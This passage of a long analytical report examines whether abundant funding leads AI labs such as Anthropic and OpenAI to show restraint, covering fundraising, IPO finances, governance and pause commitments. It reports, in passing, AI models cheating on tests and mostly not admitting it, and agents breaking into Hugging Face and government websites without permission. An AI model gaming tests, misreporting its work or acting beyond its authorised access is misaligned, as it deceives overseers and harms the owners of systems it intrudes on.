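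OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon, the best of Google's newest models in the tracker, cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported the highest rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

Google's models vary too much for the company's wealth to explain their results. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Open models from Nvidia, which can afford safety work even more easily than OpenAI, were also among the worst. Training methods, or the effort a company puts into a particular model, seem more likely to explain the differences.

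OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven lowest places. Both sell agents to businesses, which have good reasons to avoid a product that cheats, so the result may reflect customers paying for safety. If so, it came from revenue that depended on reliable behaviour, and a gift of cash might not have had the same effect.

A low score on this test doesn't mean a model is safe in general. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most didn't admit it when asked. OpenAI has the best results in Gray Swan's test, but its agents broke into Hugging Face.

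### Why so few labs can't establish a cause

Even a perfect match between wealth and safety would prove little with so few labs. Three labs can be ranked on safety in six different orders, so if money had no effect, the safety ranking would still match the wealth ranking about one time in six. Researchers usually want the odds of such a coincidence to be below one in 20. Adding smaller companies gives more data, but they differ from the leaders in so many ways that the comparison becomes less useful.

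Anthropic's founders, for example, started the company because they cared about safety, and they were also good at raising money. The company's high score could therefore come from their beliefs rather than its funding. Safety work might also attract funding, since businesses that want reliable models may bring more money to the labs that make them. Labs also copy one another's safety methods and hire one another's staff, so they are not fully independent cases.

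Cohn and Wardlaw were able to study thousands of companies and the effects of a tax holiday. A similar study of AI labs would need a sudden change in funding that affected some labs more than others, along with regular figures for each lab's safety staff and computing power. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 might provide that change, because it hurts labs that depend on investors more than those with a profitable parent company, but the labs would still have to publish the figures.

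## Whether money has let Anthropic hold back

A close look at one lab can show which of its decisions money made easier, though comparing a few labs can't show whether wealth makes them careful. Anthropic is the best lab to choose because if money lets any lab hold back, it should have let Anthropic do so. Its founders, who started the company in 2021, had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Five years after its founding, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever.

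In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and Amodei still described the pressure to survive economically as "just incredible". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him saying that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. A company with $30 billion in new cash needs that growth to survive only if it has already committed to spending on that scale. Amodei also said that Anthropic's safety work made the commercial pressure harder to bear. The money had apparently not made him feel safe, though a chief executive racing for growth may not be the best judge of how close the company is to failing.

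### How rich Anthropic became

Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, and went public on 19 November. Reports of how much the IPO raised differ because some of them count only the first batch of shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave $81.3 billion. This is the value of the 980 million shares that Anthropic (2026) put on sale the evening before, at $83 each. The banks then used an option to buy 147 million more. Some of the shares belonged to existing shareholders, who kept the proceeds, and Anthropic also sold shares privately to seven suppliers and partners. The final figures come from the closing statement by Anthropic (2026):

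| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 980.0 million | $81.3 billion |
| Banks' option | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion |
| Less shares that existing shareholders sold | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| Anthropic's proceeds from the IPO | 1,103.4 million | $91.6 billion |
| Private sale to suppliers and partners | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| Anthropic's total, before fees | 1,416.6 million | $117.6 billion |

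Investors were keen even though AI shares had been falling for weeks. A day before it set the price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It eventually sold more shares at a higher price.

Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion in return for notes that will become 1% of its shares. If the lab's value rises to $400 billion, the notes are worth $4 billion, and the lab must record a $3 billion loss under accounting rules, even though it will settle the notes with shares instead of cash. Anthropic's reported loss therefore grew as investors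 valued the company more highly. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, out of the $141 billion it had raised since it began. Blake puts cash and equivalents at $112.4 billion on 30 June. Mowshowitz's larger figure may include investments that Anthropic could sell quickly. The IPO would bring the total to between $230 billion and $249 billion, before fees and later spending.

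In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a member of an international AI standards committee proposes a test of whether the board of a company like Anthropic has real power to pause. Before a launch, the board should ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would do to cash, to the forecasts given to investors and to staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board lacks that power.

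Anthropic easily passes the cash part of this test. It reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If it earned nothing for three months and still paid every bill, it would use about 7% of its cash. Postponing a release would cost much less, because customers could keep using the older models.

The compute commitments are a bigger worry. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic paid this in equal amounts over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year. If salaries and everything else cost another $20 billion a year and growth stopped completely, the company would lose $32 billion a year, and its cash would last more than seven years. The cash would probably run out sooner, since the payments may come in bunches and customers would leave a lab whose models fell behind. But it would still last much longer than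 any delay a safety team is likely to request.

By November 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to wait if it chose to. Its finances were less comfortable in February, when it made two decisions that support opposite conclusions about whether money has let it hold back.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The American military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, the government normally keeps that label for foreign adversaries and had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

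Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that its dispute with the government endangered billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. It also told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A judge blocked the supply-chain designation and the orders in March. In August a federal court largely agreed with Anthropic that the government had retaliated against it for its views, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, Nolan reported. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

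This is the clearest case of restraint in Anthropic's record, and money probably helped. The company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so it could easily replace the contract. The wider threat was more serious. Losing $3 billion of revenue would have cost Anthropic a tenth of the money it had just raised, but it would have used up all the cash of the poorer hypothetical lab. A lab in that position might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or find a buyer.

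But money doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to refuse. Other companies with far more cash sell to the military without such conditions, so the founders' beliefs seem to be the main cause. Anthropic had also hired many people who cared about how others would use its models, and it might have lost some of them if it gave in. The March court ruling also helped by letting the company keep some government business that the orders would have ended.

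Critics could answer that the refusal was good advertising. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the press covered the dispute as a story about trust, that business customers want AI they can trust, and that Anthropic's valuation more than doubled by the end of May. However, revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, which would have raised the valuation anyway. Anthropic also couldn't have known in February that a fight with its own government would turn out well. The essay rejects the charge of hypocrisy and says that the refusal did hurt the company.

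Anthropic may continue to face consequences for its views on safety. In its prospectus, the company warned that these views could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company that treated safety only as marketing would have less reason to keep antagonizing its regulators.

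### Limiting access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding security holes in software. Instead, it invited selected organisations to use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had an equally powerful tool. By June, the programme had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

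Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, so this counts as restraint, although nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost. No American law required it to hold the model back. The $30 billion in new funding must have made it easier to postpone the income from an expensive model. Wealth may also have made Anthropic more cautious, because a rich lab has more to lose in court than a poor one, and Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. This is the same effect as in the risk-shifting example, where owners with more at stake chose the safer project.

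Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some researchers saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that drew regulators' attention to the most advanced models while the company kept building them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) used the critics' term "doom marketing", which means advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. Large customers also find it attractive to be invited to use a model that nobody else can have.

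Both explanations could be true, and they predict the same announcement. They differ on what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model that brought no prestige, but no such case is publicly known.

The restriction on models of this class was also fairly short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of its most capable class that anyone could use. Fable redirected suspicious requests about biology or hacking to an older, weaker model and notified the user each time. A second safeguard secretly gave users worse answers if it detected that they were developing a competing frontier model. Researchers found this within hours in the 319-page document that accompanied the release. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction on developing competing models. One can defend this restriction as a way to slow down less careful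 labs, but it also protected Anthropic's lead, which makes the company's motives harder to separate.

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. The order came after the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, took the White House a report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Because Anthropic had no choice, the shutdown isn't evidence for or against its restraint, though it looked like caution from outside.

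### Dropping the promise to pause

Two weeks after the February fundraise, and within days of its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic removed its best-known promise to hold back. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives the history:

| Date | Change | What else happened |
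|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first version "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic was worth about $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with descriptions that need more judgement | SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause and added non-binding goals and regular risk reports | Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
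| By June 2026 | Version 3.2 let Anthropic's independent trust demand outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers | Anthropic was worth $965 billion |

Anthropic made the promise as a small company and withdrew it after growing rich. If survival pressure had been the main obstacle to pausing, the promise should have become easier to keep as the company gained money. The withdrawal is probably the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record against the claim that ample funding produces restraint.

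Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason that had little to do with money. He told TIME that it no longer made sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the new policy that a lab which paused by itself would leave the frontier to developers with weaker protections. GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in use, and it preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic had reserved the right to change its commitments if other labs didn't match them, and it was now using that right. But GovAI warned that other labs had copied the policy and might now back away from their own commitments too.

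*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts this defence but still blames the money. On its reading, each fundraise made Anthropic more able to pause but less willing to. Even before the IPO raised Anthropic's valuation further, estimates by PitchBook, a financial data company, implied that it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation at the time. To get there from $68 billion a year in late 2026, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% every year. A lab that stops training new models is unlikely to grow that fast.

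Anthropic's valuation and its rivals' strength grew together, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. A third possible explanation is that a promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak and becomes hard to keep only when they approach the danger it describes. Anthropic's models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so it might have dropped the promise then even if it had stayed poor.

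The contrast with the Pentagon dispute is more informative. In the same month and with the same money, Anthropic refused a powerful customer but would not promise to stop training. The refusal put a large but limited amount of revenue at risk. A pause could have lost the company its place at the frontier, which its founders consider essential to having any influence and which $30 billion couldn't buy back.

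### Asking every lab to slow down

After giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic began to argue that labs should be able to pause together. On 4 June, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, published *When AI Builds Itself*. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They feared that AI would soon be able to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people might lose control of the result.

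They therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. Clark told CNN that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. A pause would require American and Chinese developers to stop at the same time, under a system that outsiders could verify, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*. If only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to the argument as summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

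Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO three days earlier, which made the timing look suspicious. Others doubted the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) noted that people had given similar warnings three years before, and that unemployment was still only 4.3%.

The idea then spread to Anthropic's competitors. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whose signatures are hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Altman said that labs might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to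 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of the most capable models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably. But American competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back as illegal, so Amodei wrote that labs would need a waiver before they could coordinate. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that within days four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The consumers based their complaint on these public statements. The lawsuit lends some support to Amodei's concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,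 called the request for a waiver a ruse and suggested other ways to arrange safety talks.

Much of the criticism was about who would gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that slowing the frontier would protect the leader from competitors. A slowdown does make a lead last longer. If one lab is six months ahead and every lab halves its speed, the others need twelve months to reach the leader's current position.

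Supporters can reply that a larger lead isn't necessarily bad for safety, since in some models of the race it lets the leader be careful. A general slowdown would also hurt Anthropic more than most, because it has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power in the expectation of rapid growth. A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask governments for the power to interrupt that growth.

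Still, a proposal requires no sacrifice until somebody acts on it, so it doesn't count as restraint. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would pace its development only if the whole industry did too. Wealth makes little difference to that position, because a lab with a hundred years of cash could still believe that slowing down alone was useless or harmful. In some models, however, slowing down alone helps considerably, even when the other labs keep racing.

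### What Anthropic told investors about self-improving AI

The prospectus is less reassuring about the competition than the essays are. Mowshowitz identifies "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan. As he reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop. So the company is pursuing a process that it also wants the world to be able to slow.

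There is no contradiction if Anthropic really believes that others will do it anyway and less carefully. A company can support a limit on the pace of AI development and still move as fast as its rivals until there is one. But this is a clear case of competitive pressure, and more money adds to it, since Anthropic can use the IPO proceeds to buy the computing power that the plan requires. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

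Some former allies no longer accept Anthropic's reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September, and on the day of the IPO he joined more than 100 people outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The argument is that a careful lab leading the race may reach the dangerous point first. Former employees also said that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

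Anthropic replied that it had sought to create a race to the top on safety and hadn't changed its vision. At least one of its own staff agrees with the critics about the danger. Trent reported that when Coxon said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Hubinger stayed at the company, so the two researchers apparently agreed about how bad the risk was but disagreed about whether working at Anthropic reduced it.

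### Who can resist the shareholders

Money from investors can encourage haste if investors control the company, so Anthropic gave its shares unequal powers. Anthropic described five classes in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | No votes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
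| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors, and in April 2026 its appointees became a majority of the board for the first time. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which protects directors who put its mission ahead of a higher price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasted this with the sale of Twitter to Musk. He said that Twitter's directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders if they had turned down such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner.

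Public shareholders therefore can't vote to force a release or sack Amodei for delaying one. Most companies have much weaker protection, and this answers part of Russell's worry that investors would remove any chief executive who slowed down alone. Money made the protection easier to obtain, because investors desperate to buy will accept shares with little voting power.

But the structure protects the founders' judgement rather than safety itself. Mowshowitz reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take control only after enough founders have left, and describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. At the IPO valuation, such a stake could cost more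 than $100 billion.

Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily judge whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the company should go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other labs' models already create. This check could matter a great deal because it covers the same reasoning that led the company to drop its promise to pause. But Sharma thinks Anthropic still needs to explain how it would resolve a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust.

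Partners and employees can also put pressure on the company without having votes. The buyers in the $26 billion private sale included Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. All three supply Anthropic with chips or data centres, and two of them compete with it. They could put pressure on Anthropic by offering it less computing power or worse terms.

A falling share price also hurts the people who have the votes. Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. Founders who plan to give away most of their wealth have less personal reason to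 chase a high share price. But if a safety delay cut the price by a quarter from its IPO level, the causes they want to support would lose $28 billion, which could give them a reason not to delay.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come when public benefit "becomes costly". The company had already passed one such test publicly, with the Pentagon, while it was still privately held. A decision not to train a model is much harder to observe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company's reports on its public benefit described its efforts but not their results, and proposed that it publish a separate statement of the risks to people other than investors. If Anthropic did postpone a training run because it could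 afford to, outsiders would probably find out only if the company told them.

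## What labs do when money runs short

If scarcity makes labs reckless, a lab should behave worse as its money runs out. The most recent test is OpenAI, which struggled to raise money in the autumn of 2026 for the first time since it released ChatGPT. Character.AI, Inflection and Stability AI, which are much smaller, got into trouble earlier, and each has already been sold, gone bankrupt or retreated.

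### How short of money OpenAI was

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors wanted the shares, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and gave investors more time to decide. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's slowing growth. Landymore reports that investors disliked how little OpenAI told them about its finances. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested.

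OpenAI was also spending much faster than it had planned. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, and by December it expected to burn $45 billion. It burned only $3.7 billion of this in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other nine months, or about $4.6 billion a month. At that rate, the $11 billion would last about ten weeks.

OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing too. At the end of November it was running at $50 billion a year, the same as in September and almost a fifth below the company's forecast, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). Competition was probably a bigger cause than the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models, which press reports partly blamed. Anthropic had released a cheaper model 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and in mid-October Google launched one at a fifth of Astra's price. Revenue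 was already flat in October, and the GPT-6.2 models didn't come out until 17 November.

Even so, OpenAI wasn't about to close. Dina reports that it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If investors pay all of the $110 billion they promised in February, and if one ignores the cash OpenAI already had and the new round, the sum is simple:

cash left at the end of 2027 = 110 − 45 − 40 = $25 billion

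This depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027. If revenue falls a fifth short of that and costs stay the same, OpenAI loses another $21 billion and has only $4 billion left. It therefore had reason to worry about surviving 2028, but it could still afford a delay of several weeks in the autumn of 2026.

### What changed before and after the squeeze

Some of the changes that look like signs of desperation began when OpenAI had plenty of money:

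| Date | What OpenAI did | Its finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Postponed advertising to work on ChatGPT | Hoped to raise another $100 billion |
| Early 2026 | Began showing adverts in ChatGPT | Announced $110 billion of investment |
| July 2026 | Showed investors a compute plan of $856 billion, up from $600 billion, and reorganised its safety teams | Hadn't yet started its autumn round |
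| August 2026 | Slowed work on its Astra model and paused some training | Hadn't yet started its autumn round |
| September 2026 | Released GPT-6, paused training again and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Was asking for $30 billion |
| November 2026 | Released GPT-6.2, named outside assessors and called for shared limits on AI | Had raised about $11 billion |
| Early December 2026 | Told staff to favour revenue that comes soon | Was still trying to reach $20 billion |

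Advertising came before the squeeze, but the squeeze has made it more important. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion a year in less than a month. OpenAI got the higher figure by projecting its takings on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days, over a full year, and even $3 billion would be only about 6% of its revenue. Adverts give a company a reason to keep people chatting for longer, which can harm vulnerable users, though adverts don't in themselves make a model more dangerous.

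OpenAI doesn't seem to have cut its research to save money. 虎嗅网 reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at public prices, 62% more than in September. No one has reported a cut to the July compute plan either, although OpenAI's suppliers may force one. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, worth about $300 billion, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December.

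It is hard to tell whether money affected the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about ten weeks after GPT-6, and some early testers hated it. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, called it almost unusable for really complex work. A rushed model might get such reviews, but the complaints were about how hard the model was to work with, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

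The change that best fits the scarcity claim came in early December. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that until the company went public, its main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. This means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives:

value today = revenue ÷ (1 + yearly discount rate)^years until it arrives

Suppose one project will earn $1 billion in six months and another will earn $3 billion in three years. A patient company that discounts future earnings by 10% a year values them today at $0.95 billion and $2.25 billion, so it chooses the slower project. An impatient company that uses a rate of 60% values them at $0.79 billion and $0.73 billion, so it chooses the faster one. OpenAI hasn't published its rate. Whatever the rate, choosing projects by their discounted earnings would disfavor research that might prevent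 a disaster in three years but will never earn anything, unless managers exempt that research.

### Whether OpenAI cut safety work

There is no public report that OpenAI cut its safety staff, testing or spending because of the autumn squeeze. The most detailed accounts describe new sales partnerships, more advertising and Brockman's memo, but no safety cuts. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because the reporters were writing about money and OpenAI doesn't publish a safety budget.

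The changes that worried critics most came before the squeeze. OpenAI had shortened its safety tests by the spring of 2025, and its head of safety left in July 2026, the same month as the dispute over its Preparedness team. The agent incidents also came too early for the squeeze to explain them. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and Fortune reported that most were from May or June. At that time OpenAI had recently announced the largest investment in its history.

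OpenAI also showed restraint while it was asking for money. In August, before the autumn round, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and said that its other research, training and products continued. On 25 September, while trying to raise the full $30 billion, it stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models without saying when they would resume, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026).

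Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would do unauthorised things along the way. One would expect a desperate lab to have released it, since an impressive model is the best thing to show investors during a funding round.

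There are reasons not to make too much of this. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and Brockman was due at the White House the next day, so releasing a model with the same fault would have looked terrible. OpenAI may not have known yet that the funding round would go badly. It also released a different model four days after the pause began, and Le Recul notes that OpenAI itself rated that model's hacking abilities "critical". Still, the company later said that the September pause hurt it competitively, and its flat revenue since then makes this believable.

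Anthropic, which had far more money to spare, paused too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic had said in August it didn't need to slow down. By 2 September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), it had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training because of worries about rogue agents. Anthropic has also said that it delayed the main training of a new model by six weeks, though no accident had prompted it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). That delay is the kind of restraint that supporters of abundant capital would hope for, and it partly makes up for the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, but two labs are too few to show that money explains the difference.

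OpenAI's funding squeeze is also very recent. The company probably planned and paid for much of the work on GPT-6.2 before the funding round ran into trouble, so the effects of any cut made in November might not show up until 2027.

### Character.AI had money when the alleged harms began

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two leading researchers who had worked on the LaMDA chatbot at Google, left in 2021 because of the company's caution about releasing chatbots. They founded Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters. Shazeer later explained that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

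The new company opened its service to the public in September 2022. In March 2023 it raised $150 million, which valued it at $1 billion. A 14-year-old boy in Florida started using the service the following month and died by suicide in February 2024. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had used it died in November 2023. Their families later sued and alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep children talking, had let them have sexual conversations with minors, and had failed to get help for children who wrote about suicide.

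These alleged harms began when Character.AI was well funded for a company of its size, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for them. But it was training its own models and would soon need more money than it had raised, so it was under pressure to grow. That pressure gives a company a reason to keep users talking, however much money it has.

In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. Most of the money went to shareholders. Character.AI then stopped training its own large models, which had become too expensive, and relied more on models built by others.

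Character.AI became more careful as it became weaker. After the Florida boy's mother sued in October 2024, it added warnings and made a separate version for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, although they were some of its keenest users. Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity pushed it to make these changes. So a company with less money can still give up customers if keeping them is likely to cost more.

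The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its safety record may have contributed to its financial trouble, since lawsuits are expensive and it lost users by banning teenagers. This can mislead anyone comparing rich and poor labs. If harmful products lead to lawsuits and lawsuits lead to bankruptcy, bankrupt companies will have worse safety records even if a lack of money never made any of them careless. Cohn and Wardlaw checked for this in their study of workplace injuries, but nobody can do the same with one chatbot company.

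Bankruptcy also created the risk that Character.AI would sell users' very private conversations with its characters, which were among the few valuable things it had left. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to selling them. In December the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and would get the data of adult users but not of under-18s. If a frontier lab went bankrupt, its most valuable asset might be a dangerous model, and its creditors would want to sell it to the highest bidder.

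### Inflection and Stability AI chose other ways out

A lab that is running short of money can sell most of what it has while it is still worth something, rather than gamble. Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind founded in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, did this. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and built a friendly chatbot called Pi, which earned very little. In March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, which was enough to repay investors with a small profit. The rest of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

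Inflection's situation resembles that of the invented lab whose shareholders could expect 32 from a rushed release or take 40 from a richer company. Its latest model was good but not the best, its team was intact, and Microsoft wanted both. Nobody knows whether Inflection would have taken bigger risks without Microsoft's offer. It also left the race before its money ran out, so it is better evidence about labs that expect trouble than about labs that are already desperate.

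Stability AI waited much longer. It became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and change. It raised $101 million that October, then spent far more on computing power than it earned, and by early 2024 it owed large sums to its suppliers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned that March, and the company cut jobs soon after. In June new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and waived $300 million in future payments. Stability AI survived as a smaller company that mostly makes tools for film, music and advertising.

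Of these cases, the original release of Stable Diffusion comes closest to a gamble. Users could easily remove its safety filter, and some made sexual images of real people and of children. Stability AI released it before receiving its first large investment, and the excitement about the release helped attract that investment. In November 2022, a month after announcing the money, the company released a new version trained on data it had filtered to remove explicit images. The scarcity claim predicts this order of events. But Mostaque had long argued for open models on principle, and politicians and campaigners had criticised the first version, so money may have had little to do with either decision.

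The company really was in trouble in early 2024, and it dealt with its debts by shrinking. Its suppliers had a reason to help, since they would have received even less if it had gone bankrupt.

### What happens to the race when a lab leaves

A lab that sells itself leaves one fewer independent competitor, which makes the race safer in some models. But its researchers usually keep working on AI, so it matters who hires them. In the simple two-lab race described earlier, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4. Now suppose a third lab closes, and its staff add 0.1 to the capability of whoever hires them:

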